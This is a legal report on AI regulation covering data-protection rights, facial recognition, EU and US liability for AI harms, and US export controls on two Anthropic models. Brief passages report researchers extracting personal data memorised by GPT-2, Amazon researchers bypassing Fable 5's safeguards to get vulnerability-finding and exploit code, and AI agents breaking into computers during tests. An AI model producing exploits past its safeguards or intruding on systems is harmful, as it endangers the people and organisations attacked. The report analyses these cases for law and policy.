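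A rule that only the lender's final refusal counts as a decision would do far more damage. It would reverse *SCHUFA*, and Article 86 would not make up for the loss. The bank could truthfully explain that the agency's score was too low. It might not even be a deployer if it bought the score without operating the system. The agency operated the system but did not decide on the loan. This would leave a protective gap, because neither company would have to explain to Ilse how her data produced the score. No text under negotiation contains this rule, but legislators could create it by accident in rewriting Article 22.

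The Council's position on access requests is a more immediate concern because, Cornelißen reports, it would make it easier for companies to refuse requests as unfounded or excessive. If the agency refused Ilse's request on that ground, she might turn to Article 86 and ask the bank. The bank could answer that EU law already provides the right, and that she had merely failed to use it successfully. A court could reject this argument by reading "to the extent" generously. Legislators could avoid the dispute by making Article 86 apply whenever the person has not received an explanation.

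### Personal data inside a model

Training spreads what a language model learns across billions of numbers called weights, so the model has no file on a person that can be looked up and deleted, as a bank's customer file can. Even so, in 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data, including one person's name, address and phone number.

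Data protection authorities have disagreed about whether a language model itself legally contains personal data. Hamburg's authority argued in 2024 that a model's weights contain none, so people's rights apply only to its inputs and outputs. The EDPB took a stricter view in an opinion that December, which considers a model anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Carlini's result supports the EDPB, since a company can hardly deny that a model contains an address that anyone can extract from it.

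Even on the stricter view, the rights are difficult to use. In 2025 a Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, complained to his country's data protection authority that ChatGPT had falsely described him as the murderer of two of his children, alongside true details such as his home town. OpenAI can stop the chatbot from repeating the story by filtering its answers or letting it search the web, but neither changes the model's weights. Retraining the model without the data is expensive. Methods for making a trained model "unlearn" something are cheaper, but they can leave traces that a determined user can recover. If someone requests access to their data, the company can search whatever training data it has kept, but this does not show what the model retained.

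The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, but it leaves individuals' rights over a model to the GDPR. Under the GDPR, an authority can order a company to delete data it used unlawfully and, in serious cases, the whole model. But few authorities will want to destroy a product with millions of users because of one complaint, even a justified one.

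The draft exception for sensitive data could make erasure even harder. One ground for demanding erasure is that a company has processed the data unlawfully. A person would lose that ground if the exception made it lawful for traces of their medical history to remain in a model. They could still object to the processing, but the company could cite compelling reasons to continue.

The Council's condition that such data must not reach third parties would offer some protection in return. A filter may be enough to meet the condition for a chatbot that runs on the company's own servers, but not for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the filter. Read strictly, the condition would stop a developer from publishing the weights of a model it knew had memorised patients' records.

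### Police facial recognition

Police investigations fall under the Law Enforcement Directive rather than the GDPR. The directive lets police use biometric data such as face scans only where strictly necessary, with appropriate safeguards and normally under a law that authorises it. Article 5 of the AI Act adds a ban on live face recognition in public places.

A city's police might want to scan the crowd at a football match for known pickpockets. Under the Law Enforcement Directive alone, they could argue that the scans are strictly necessary and point to a national law that allows them. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits the scans because catching pickpockets is not among its permitted purposes. The newer law therefore overrides a permission in the older one and better protects the people in the crowd.

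Recital 38 of the AI Act treats Article 5 as the more specific law on live biometric identification by police, which prevails over the Law Enforcement Directive's rules on biometric data. But Article 2(7) leaves the directive intact and does not list Article 5 among the exceptions. A search that meets Article 5 should still have to meet the directive, although a police force might use the recital to argue otherwise. The recital is meant to stop police from relying on the directive to escape Article 5's ban, and police can obey both laws at once. The directive's rules on deletion and independent supervision therefore still apply to a permitted search, such as one for a missing child.

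If the police instead record the match and search the footage the next morning, Article 5 does not apply, because the recognition is no longer live. From December 2027, Article 26 will forbid untargeted searches. It will also require police to get approval for searches, except when they first identify a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence, which is probably the most common reason to search footage. Police forces whose systems were on the market before that date may have until August 2030 to comply. Until they must comply, the directive is the main protection, and how well it works depends on whether authorities enforce its strict necessity requirement.

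Data protection law sometimes covers uses of AI that the AI Act does not clearly ban. In 2021 Sweden's data protection authority fined the national police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used Clearview AI, an American service that matches faces against billions of photographs from the internet. The AI Act bans AI systems that build such databases by indiscriminate scraping, but its wording does not clearly cover a police officer who searches a database that somebody else built abroad. The Swedish police broke a national law based on the EU's Law Enforcement Directive, which Article 2(7) of the AI Act leaves in force.

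The AI Act can fill a gap in the directive's right of access. Someone arrested after a false match can ask the police for their data under the directive, but its list of what police must disclose does not include the logic of an automated system. Article 86 of the AI Act can therefore apply, and the police would have to explain what part the match played in the arrest, unless EU or national law restricts the right to an explanation. Police will often be able to rely on such a restriction while an investigation is open.

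## AI law and compensation for harm

The EU's AI Act lets authorities fine companies that break it, but gives the people they harm no claim for damages. An injured person can complain to a national authority, and consumer organisations can ask a court to stop a breach. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) points out that the Act imposes duties that apply before any harm occurs and has no civil liability rules of its own.

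In September 2022 the European Commission proposed two other laws on compensation. A new Product Liability Directive would make manufacturers pay for harm from defective products even if they had been careful. An AI Liability Directive would help people who sue under national fault law, where the victim has to prove that somebody was careless. The Product Liability Directive became law in 2024, but the Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025.

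### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

Suppose fraud-detection software wrongly flags a small bakery, and the bakery can't take card payments for a week. The bakery has no contract with the software's maker. To win damages, it must prove that the maker was careless, that the bakery lost money, and that the carelessness caused the false alarm. The last point is the hardest to prove, because the bakery cannot see how the software reached its result.

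The AI Liability Directive would have made causation easier to prove through what the European Parliament's *AI liability directive* calls a rebuttable "presumption of causality". Once the bakery had proved carelessness and shown that it probably influenced the result, the court would have presumed that the carelessness caused the result unless the maker disproved it. Courts could also have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. But each country would still have decided which losses count. French law generally compensates people for money they lose through someone's carelessness, while German law usually also requires an injury or damage to property, so the presumption might have helped a bakery in France but not one in Germany.

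The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", and it had confirmed the decision by July (Euronews, 2025). Commissioner Jozef Síkela explained the decision more fully to Parliament in October 2026, saying that the Commission had supported the directive but national governments were very reluctant, and that the AI Act and the Product Liability Directive already cover some aspects of liability (Soares, 2026, *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad*). US vice-president JD Vance had criticised EU regulation of AI shortly before the February announcement. *Anatomy of a Fall* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) accepts that this may have contributed but notes that the proposal was already in trouble.

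Parliament was also divided. Its internal market committee recommended rejecting the proposal in May 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, the committee called it redundant and complained that the Commission's impact assessment relied on hypothetical scenarios and had no market data. Agence Europe's *MEPs Axel Voss and Brando Benifei want European Commission to resurrect AI* reports that Voss and Benifei, prominent members from rival groups, asked the Commission to bring the directive back. According to Soares, Benifei answers the charge of redundancy by arguing that fines punish a breach without compensating anyone, and that fault and causation remain hard to prove when an AI system makes its own decisions.

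Benifei is right about the AI Act, but the withdrawn text may not have solved the problem. In *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability*, a study for Parliament's legal affairs committee, Bertolini (2025) expected withdrawal to leave companies and victims with different rules in each country, but rated keeping the proposal unchanged as even worse. Claimants would have had to prove so much before the presumption helped them that courts would probably have kept using more familiar national rules. Bertolini would instead make a single operator, whoever controls and profits from a high-risk system, pay for the harm the system causes, regardless of fault.

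The withdrawal did not remove any existing rights, so it did not open a protective gap. The bakery is in the same legal position as if the EU had never legislated on AI.

The argument over AI liability rules resumed in October 2026, after AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, quotes Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green MEP, who compared AI to an exploding phone charger and wants its makers to pay for harm in the same way. They already have to pay if an AI product burns down a house. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right MEP, replied that the AI Act gives Europe a full rulebook. However, the Act does not provide compensation for people who are harmed.

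Van Sparrentak also wants liability to cover testing and development. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, describes several members' concern that people and European businesses are not fully protected when a large company's experiment causes harm. The Product Liability Directive covers only products placed on the EU market or put into service there, and it compensates only natural persons. If an AI agent damages a company's servers during a test, the company therefore has to rely on ordinary fault law. According to Stanciuc, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

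### What the Product Liability Directive covers

The new directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. A 1985 directive still covers older products. Member states must write the new directive into national law by the same date. If a country misses this deadline, a victim cannot enforce the directive directly against a company but may have a claim against the state.

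The EU's 1985 product liability directive did not clearly cover software. The *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines software as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud. An AI developer counts as a manufacturer, and so does a company that puts its own brand on someone else's system.

The date a product was placed on the market is easy to establish for a lawnmower but harder for a cloud service that has been online since 2023. The service comes under the new directive if its provider substantially modifies it after the deadline, and according to a recital, an AI system's continuous learning can count as such a modification. EU guidance on product safety uses a similar test, based on whether an update changed the product in a way the first risk assessment didn't anticipate and whether it increased the risk. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) objects that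 the guidance assumes separate updates, whereas an AI agent's behaviour can change continuously without anyone releasing a new version. Someone injured by such a service in 2027 may first have to argue about which directive applies. It should be much easier to show that the new one does if the provider has replaced the underlying model since the deadline.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider any ability the product has to learn after it is sold. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

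Bertolini sees a weakness in this definition. An MRI machine that short-circuits and burns a patient is unsafe, but diagnostic software that misses a tumour may only have performed badly, and the directive does not cover poor performance as such. However, the directive requires courts to consider whether a product meant to prevent damage failed to do so, and gives a smoke alarm as an example. A patient could fairly argue that cancer-detection software is the same kind of product.

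The claimant has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. Once they have made a plausible case, the court must order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent the kind of damage the claimant suffered. If a defect is established and the damage is typical of it, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage.

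Article 10(4) may be the most useful provision for people injured by AI. If proof remains excessively difficult even after disclosure, for instance because the technology is complex, the court presumes a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI system works. The company can rebut this presumption and all the others.

Bertolini objects that nobody can predict how judges will apply words such as "excessive". A lenient court could come close to making the company pay on proof of damage alone, while a strict one could dismiss a claim on identical facts. Claimants must also win disclosure in court, which costs money, and few people sued under the old directive partly because litigation was so expensive. These are good reasons to doubt that claims will become common, but weaker reasons to prefer the old rules, whose text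 gave victims none of this help.

### Defences and the limit on stricter national rules

A company is not liable if it proves that it never placed the product on the market, or that the defect probably arose after the product was placed on the market. It cannot use the second defence if the defect was caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within its control. Contracts cannot exclude liability to the injured person, and national law cannot cap it.

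The defence most likely to matter for AI protects a company if, while it controlled the product, scientific knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect. A developer might argue that no known test would have revealed the failure in its model. The injured person would answer that everyone knew such models fail unpredictably and the developer sold it anyway. Courts will have to decide whether the "defect" is the specific failure or the model's general unreliability. Member states may remove this defence for particular types of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest.

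Complying with safety law is not in itself a defence. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which discusses the Commission's proposal, predicts that claims over systems that meet the AI Act's technical standards will become "much more difficult, if not impossible". It is plausible that claims will become more difficult, since courts take safety requirements into account. But the directive excuses a company only if complying with a legal requirement caused the defect. Few companies could show this, because the AI Act's requirements are general and leave most design choices to the developer.

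The directive is also a full harmonisation measure, so member states cannot give victims of defective products more protection than it does, except where it allows them to. The EU's Court of Justice read the 1985 directive the same way in *González Sánchez* (2002). A Spanish patient had caught hepatitis C from a blood transfusion and wanted to rely on an older, more generous Spanish consumer law. The Court held that the directive could restrict rights under that law if they were also based on a product being defective.

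The directive does not affect claims based on contract, carelessness, or strict liability that does not depend on a defect. Italy, for example, could not make it easier to prove that a delivery robot was defective, but it could make the robot's operator pay for every injury the robot causes.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive provides compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers property damage, unless the owner uses the property only for work, and the loss of data not used professionally. It does not cover the defective product itself. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and pure economic loss (money lost without any injury or damage) do not trigger liability under it.

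These exclusions matter because many AI systems make decisions about money and opportunities. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear losses caused by its AI agent. The directive would not help them, since it makes a company that sells an agent under its own brand liable for harm to people but not for lost money. A customer would have to bring a contract claim and show that the bank's terms were unfair or did not cover the loss.

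Other EU laws cover part of what the directive leaves out. If a hiring system rejects someone because of their ethnicity, that person can sue under equality law, and once they show facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to disprove it. A person harmed by unlawful use of their data can claim compensation under the GDPR. Neither law helps the bakery. *The Institutional Window* (2026) notes that national contract and tort law still covers negligent professional services, so a patient whose doctor carelessly trusts an AI diagnosis would sue the doctor much as before. The patient might also have a claim against the software's maker if the software was defective.

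The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a volunteer publishes a navigation model, a manufacturer builds it into a delivery robot, and the model steers the robot into a cyclist, the manufacturer is liable under the directive but the volunteer is not. If a hobbyist instead puts the model into a home-made robot, the cyclist may have only a fault claim against the hobbyist. A company that gives software away may still be acting commercially, particularly if it collects personal data in exchange.

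It is also uncertain whether bad advice can make a chatbot a defective product. Under the directive, information is not a product. In *Krone* (2021), decided under the old directive, an Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes, and a reader suffered a toxic reaction. The Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company could cite this case if its chatbot gave the same advice. But the chatbot's software would have generated the advice, and according to a recital, software can cause damage "through its execution". The argument for treating chatbots differently from newspapers seems stronger, but the question will remain open until a court rules.

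### The same injury in 2027 and 2029

Jonas has diabetes and kidney disease. He wears an insulin pump whose software learned dosing from other patients' records. One night the pump gives him far too much insulin, and he has a seizure that leaves him unable to work. The training data included almost nobody with kidney disease, and the pump keeps no log of how it calculated each dose. The pump is high-risk under the AI Act because it needs a third-party assessment under medical device law.

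Suppose this happens on 15 March 2027, with a pump that the maker supplied in January. The new Product Liability Directive applies, but the AI Act's requirements on training data and logs do not yet, because the high-risk duties for AI in products start only on 2 August 2028 (Lewis Silkin, 2026). So Jonas cannot use a breach of those requirements to make the court presume a defect.

The missing log is the claimant's biggest problem. A recital of the directive gives a missing log as an example of a breach that triggers the presumption, but only where the law requires the product to keep one. A disclosure order would not help either, because the maker never had a log to disclose.

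Jonas still has a reasonable case. Medical device law already requires makers to manage foreseeable risks and support their safety claims with clinical evidence, and a breach of those rules triggers the same presumption. Kidney disease is common among people with diabetes, so the maker should have considered it. He could also argue that the overdose was an obvious malfunction, or rely on Article 10(4). He might cite the AI Act's future data requirements as a guide to the safety that patients can expect, though the maker would reply that the EU deliberately postponed them.

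If the injury happens on 15 March 2029 instead, the result depends on when the maker first sold that model of pump.

| What Jonas can rely on | March 2027 | March 2029, model first sold after 2 August 2028 | March 2029, older model with an unchanged design |
|---|---|---|---|
| The new directive | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the maker supplied his pump after 9 December 2026 |
| Presumed defect for breach of device law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
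| Presumed defect for unrepresentative data or missing logs under the AI Act | No | Yes | No |
| Presumed defect for withheld evidence or an obvious malfunction | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lower standard of proof under Article 10(4) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The older model matters because the two laws use different dates. Whether the directive applies depends on when the maker supplied the individual pump, while the AI Act's exemption for existing systems depends on when the maker first sold the model. Patients who get the older model would therefore never gain the presumption based on the AI Act, and the maker has a reason to put off any software improvement that would end the exemption.

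Because of the delay, Jonas does not get a new advantage, but he keeps the rights he already had. The delay also matters less for hiring, credit and most of the other uses in Annex III, because they rarely cause the kind of harm that the directive compensates. The factory robot's case is more like the pump's, because a breach of the Commission's AI rules for machinery should trigger the presumption once those rules apply.

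### How regulation can end an injury claim in the United States

Most American injury claims arise under state law, so a federal safety statute can preempt them. The Supreme Court blocked a patient's claim over a medical device and, a year later, allowed another patient's claim over a drug.

A balloon catheter burst in Charles Riegel's artery during a heart procedure in 1996, and he needed emergency bypass surgery. He and his wife sued the maker, Medtronic, under New York law. The FDA had approved the catheter's design, and the federal statute on medical devices bars states from imposing safety requirements "different from, or in addition to" the federal ones. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held 8–1 that the duties behind an ordinary negligence claim count as such requirements. The statute provided no compensation in place of the claims it displaced, which left a protective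 gap. Patients can still sue under state law if the maker violated the federal requirements.

Diana Levine, a professional musician, lost her right forearm to gangrene after a clinic injected her with the anti-nausea drug Phenergan and it entered an artery. The FDA had approved the drug's label, which warned about this danger but did not forbid the method of injection. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three that she could keep her damages, because Congress had not written a preemption clause for prescription drugs and Wyeth could have strengthened the warning without waiting for the FDA's permission.

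The majority in *Riegel* defended preemption by arguing that a jury sees the patient a device injured but not the patients it saved, and so may demand a design that does more harm overall. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, doubted that Congress had meant to take away injured patients' remedies in a law it passed to protect them. The majority in *Wyeth* added that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and that lawsuits reveal unknown dangers. This last argument applies strongly to AI, where developers usually know far more about their systems than any regulator does.

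Frontier AI laws currently look more like the law in *Wyeth*. Under California's SB 53 and its New York and Illinois counterparts, regulators do not approve individual models, and developers remain free to make their models safer. A federal licensing law with a clause like the one in *Riegel* could bar injury claims. Even in medicine, *Riegel* covers few AI products, because most reach the market through a lighter FDA procedure that compares them with existing devices. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court allowed injury claims over a device cleared through that procedure.

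### Proposals to limit developers' liability

The White House framework of March 2026 asks Congress to stop states from penalising AI developers when somebody else uses their models unlawfully. A developer does not choose its users' crimes and cannot foresee all of them, as supporters can point out, but state negligence law already takes account of what a company could foresee and prevent. Suppose a developer ignores repeated warnings that its image generator's filter does not work, and a stranger then uses the generator to make fake nude pictures of a student. If the stranger is anonymous, the developer may be the only party the student can sue.

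Whether she could still do so would depend on the word "penalise". Fines and punitive damages are penalties, but ordinary compensation arguably isn't. A developer would certainly argue that it is, since *Riegel* treated a claim for damages as a way of regulating. Congress could avoid the dispute by stating whether the ban covers compensation.

In the same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft with a saving clause for generally applicable law, including common law. The student's negligence claim would have a much better chance under that clause. Supporters can argue that courts have adapted negligence law to new technologies for more than a century. Companies object that fifty states' courts could set fifty different standards of care. Like the similar exemption in the Great American AI Act, though, the clause may not protect a right to sue that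 a state creates specifically for AI. Courts could also read it narrowly, as in the Honda airbag case.

Other members of Congress want more liability. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators favours civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced models. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House Democrat's draft that would make it easier to sue developers.

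The broadest state proposal to protect developers was the Illinois General Assembly's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026). It covered "critical harms", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The model had to have either helped someone create or use a weapon of mass destruction, or acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. If the developer had published a safety protocol, followed it before release and published a transparency report, it would have been liable only for critical harms it caused intentionally or recklessly.

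The bill would therefore have excused carelessness only when the consequences were worst. If a negligent developer's model enabled an attack that seriously injured 99 people, all of them could sue, but if it seriously injured 100, none of them could, even though the developer had done the same thing.

The conditions were also easy to meet. The bill required a protocol to describe the developer's tests and safeguards but set no minimum standard for them. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify for immunity in Illinois by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, which provides for codes of practice. The clause did not expressly require the developer to keep that promise. The European code is voluntary and gives companies no immunity in Europe.

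Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, reports that OpenAI supported the bill. The case for it is that developers would have had a strong reason to publish and follow safety protocols, and could have invested without risking bankruptcy from one disaster. Critics call it unusually permissive, according to PPC Land. Liability for negligence gives developers a reason to do more than their own protocols require, and the bill would have removed that reason for the most serious risks.

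The Illinois senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee in May 2026, the last action listed on the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* page. Illinois did pass SB 315, but it contains no private right of action, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Injured people there must therefore still rely on ordinary state law.

Nuclear law offers a different solution to the concern that damages from a catastrophe would exceed what any AI developer could pay. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits the liability of American nuclear operators, but in return requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a common pool that pays victims. SB 3444 included a limit on liability but did not require insurance or a common pool.

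## Export controls used to govern AI models

Liability law compensates people after an AI system harms them, while export controls can stop a company from sharing the system at all. In June 2026 the US government applied export controls to two models from the American developer Anthropic, which then switched both off worldwide. Congress wrote the export statute to keep sensitive goods and know-how from foreign rivals, and it contains no safety test for AI models.

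### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the Export Administration Regulations under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The regulations cover goods, software and "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. BIS publishes a list of sensitive items, and a company may need a licence to send a listed item to certain countries. Most products are not listed and can go to most countries without a licence.

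BIS can also require a licence based on who might use an item and for what purpose. It can impose this requirement on a single company through a private "is informed" letter, which takes effect immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China.

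BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* defines an export to include releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, which is known as a deemed export. If a laboratory in California shows controlled designs to an Indian engineer on a work visa, it has exported them to India. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

| What a US developer shares with a foreign person | Do the export regulations cover it? | How settled is this? |
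|---|---|---|
| Source code | Yes, unless published | Established by the text |
| Model weights | Probably | Widely accepted, but no current list entry names them |
| Unpublished technical documents | Yes, if they contain "technology" | Established, but depends on the document |
| A model's answers | Perhaps, if an answer would help someone build or use a controlled item | Legal argument |
| Use of a model through a website or programming interface | No, on BIS's earlier view | Disputed since June 2026 |

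Even when export regulations cover an item, a company needs a licence only if the Commerce Control List or a letter from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires one. The Biden administration added some model weights to the list in January 2025, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three BIS opinions from 2009 to 2014, which conclude that using software on a remote server is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law did not cover it.

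### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organisations for defending computer systems.

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could access either model. The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties (News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026)). The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not bar from using them.

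Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A report by Amazon researchers prompted the letter. They had got past Fable 5's safeguards and made it find software vulnerabilities, and in one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

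The government and Anthropic disagree about how serious this was. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) reports the government's side as told by David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks described the technique as making a cyber weapon operable and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow flaw. It later found that every model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same exploit code (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic's account is more convincing on the public evidence, though officials may have known something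 they could not publish.

On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", according to Fortune (2026). He withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often.

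Anthropic also promised to look for security risks, work with the government on standards for releasing models, and report malicious activity. *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), from the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that the detailed terms remain secret and that Commerce reserved the right to reimpose the controls. The withdrawal letter set no criteria for reimposing them and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal.

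### Whether Commerce had the power

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One, in the 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, section 744.22 of the regulations, concerns military intelligence users in particular countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave Commerce some factual basis for worrying about such users, but calls it unprecedented to apply these grounds to every foreigner.

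It is also doubtful that using a model is an export. As Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains, someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but never sees its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a rival can collect enough answers to train a copy, a process called distillation. The essay compares this to recovering source code from object code, the version of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can do that with effort, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. This is a strong argument against the order, at least as it applies to foreigners inside the United States.

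Rozenshtein also suggests that some of the model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they helped someone carry out a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers, so this theory would support a narrower order better than the one he issued.

*Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that an American legal software company with Canadian developers challenged the order in June, which gave a court the chance to settle the matter. Lutnick withdrew the order a week after the company filed its claim, so the judge may have nothing left to decide.

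Anthropic had few options besides negotiating or applying for licences. Under the regulations, a company can generally appeal a BIS decision to the under secretary who runs the bureau, but this decision came from the under secretary's superior. The 2018 statute also exempts export decisions from most rules on public consultation and court review, although a company can still argue that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution.

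Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed the consultation process for emerging technologies and given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem (Office of Representative Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary, later told a House committee that no other department had reviewed the order and that none needed to, according to S&P Global (2026).

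### An old law in place of a missing one

Bullock objects that the government had to improvise with powers not designed for frontier AI. The order fit the problem poorly because it restricted access by nationality. Under the order, an American criminal who knew the Amazon technique could have kept using Fable 5, and only Anthropic's inability to check nationality prevented this. The order also excluded security specialists in allied countries and foreign engineers who might have helped fix the flaw.

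The best defence of the order is that Commerce had nothing else it could use quickly. An executive order of 2 June had set up a voluntary scheme for testing models before release and expressly ruled out compulsory licensing. Just Security concludes that without broader safety rules, Commerce may have to send private letters to individual companies. If the flaw had given anyone with a Fable 5 account the full hacking abilities of Mythos 5, waiting for Congress would have been reckless.

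This justifies a quick, temporary halt, but not the lack of a deadline, written evidence and an independent review once the model was offline. Anthropic itself says the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair statutory process, and members of Congress have proposed several. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes one of them, the AI Kill Switch Act.

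The order has also changed the voluntary scheme. Kessler told the committee that BIS could restrict a model's distribution if its developer stayed out, and that companies now knew this. Early testing by the government may well make the public safer. But officials have discretion over whether to restrict a model, and nobody outside the government can enforce Anthropic's promises.

### When another government wants to inspect the model

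Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself, including by requesting source code (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). Under Article 101 of the AI Act, a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower limit for refusals, but Article 101 sets the same limit for all the breaches it lists. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that by October the Office had sent requests to both companies about security, outside evaluation and monitoring.

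An American developer may have to send the EU's AI Office a report on how it trained a model. Emailing the report to Brussels is an export if it contains unpublished technology, but the developer needs a licence only if that technology is on the Commerce Control List or covered by a letter from the Commerce Department. Since the rule on model weights no longer applies, developers can probably send most such reports without a licence.

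On Commerce's reading, a letter like the one of 12 June would bar the AI Office's staff from even querying the model without a licence, because they are foreign nationals. The AI Act has no exception for a developer whose own government forbids disclosure. The developer could ask Commerce for a licence, or argue that it was not at fault, since the Commission can fine only intentional or negligent breaches. No such conflict arose in June because the AI Office's powers had not yet taken effect.

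An export ban could also open a protective gap even if the two laws don't conflict. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models placed on the EU market. If Commerce kept a new model out of Europe from the start, the AI Office would probably have no right to inspect it, even though an attacker could use the model against a European hospital. This is an inference from the Act's scope that no court has considered.

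Europe's experience with Mythos suggests that licensing is only part of the problem. *Early users of Anthropic's Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the June order cut off the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, while some American companies kept access to an earlier preview. *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (Euronews, 2026) reports that ENISA did not get access to Mythos 5 until September. The controls had ended more than two months earlier. ENISA also depends on developers' cooperation, because the AI Act gives the Commission, not ENISA, the power to demand access.

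Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release but did not get to test Mythos 5.1 before it launched on 1 September. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* describes this as Anthropic's decision and does not mention a licence requirement. A foreign evaluator with no legal right to access can therefore lose it even when export law allows the test.

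### Published weights and China

The US regulations do not apply to published software and technology, which eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines as material available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Anthropic could plausibly have relied on this exemption for Fable 5. That argument seems weak, because the public could use the model but not copy it. Weights that anyone can download and share fit the exemption much better, although some "open" licences restrict redistribution, so whether the exemption covers those weights is open to dispute.

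The EU's AI Act has a narrower exemption. Developers of free and open-source general-purpose models are exempt from most documentation duties, but still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not cover the largest models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk. A very large open model can therefore be outside US export control while its developer still has to assess its risks under EU law. A small open model is also outside export control, and its developer has few duties under the Act. For both, safeguards need to be in place before release to be useful, because an order to withdraw a model cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

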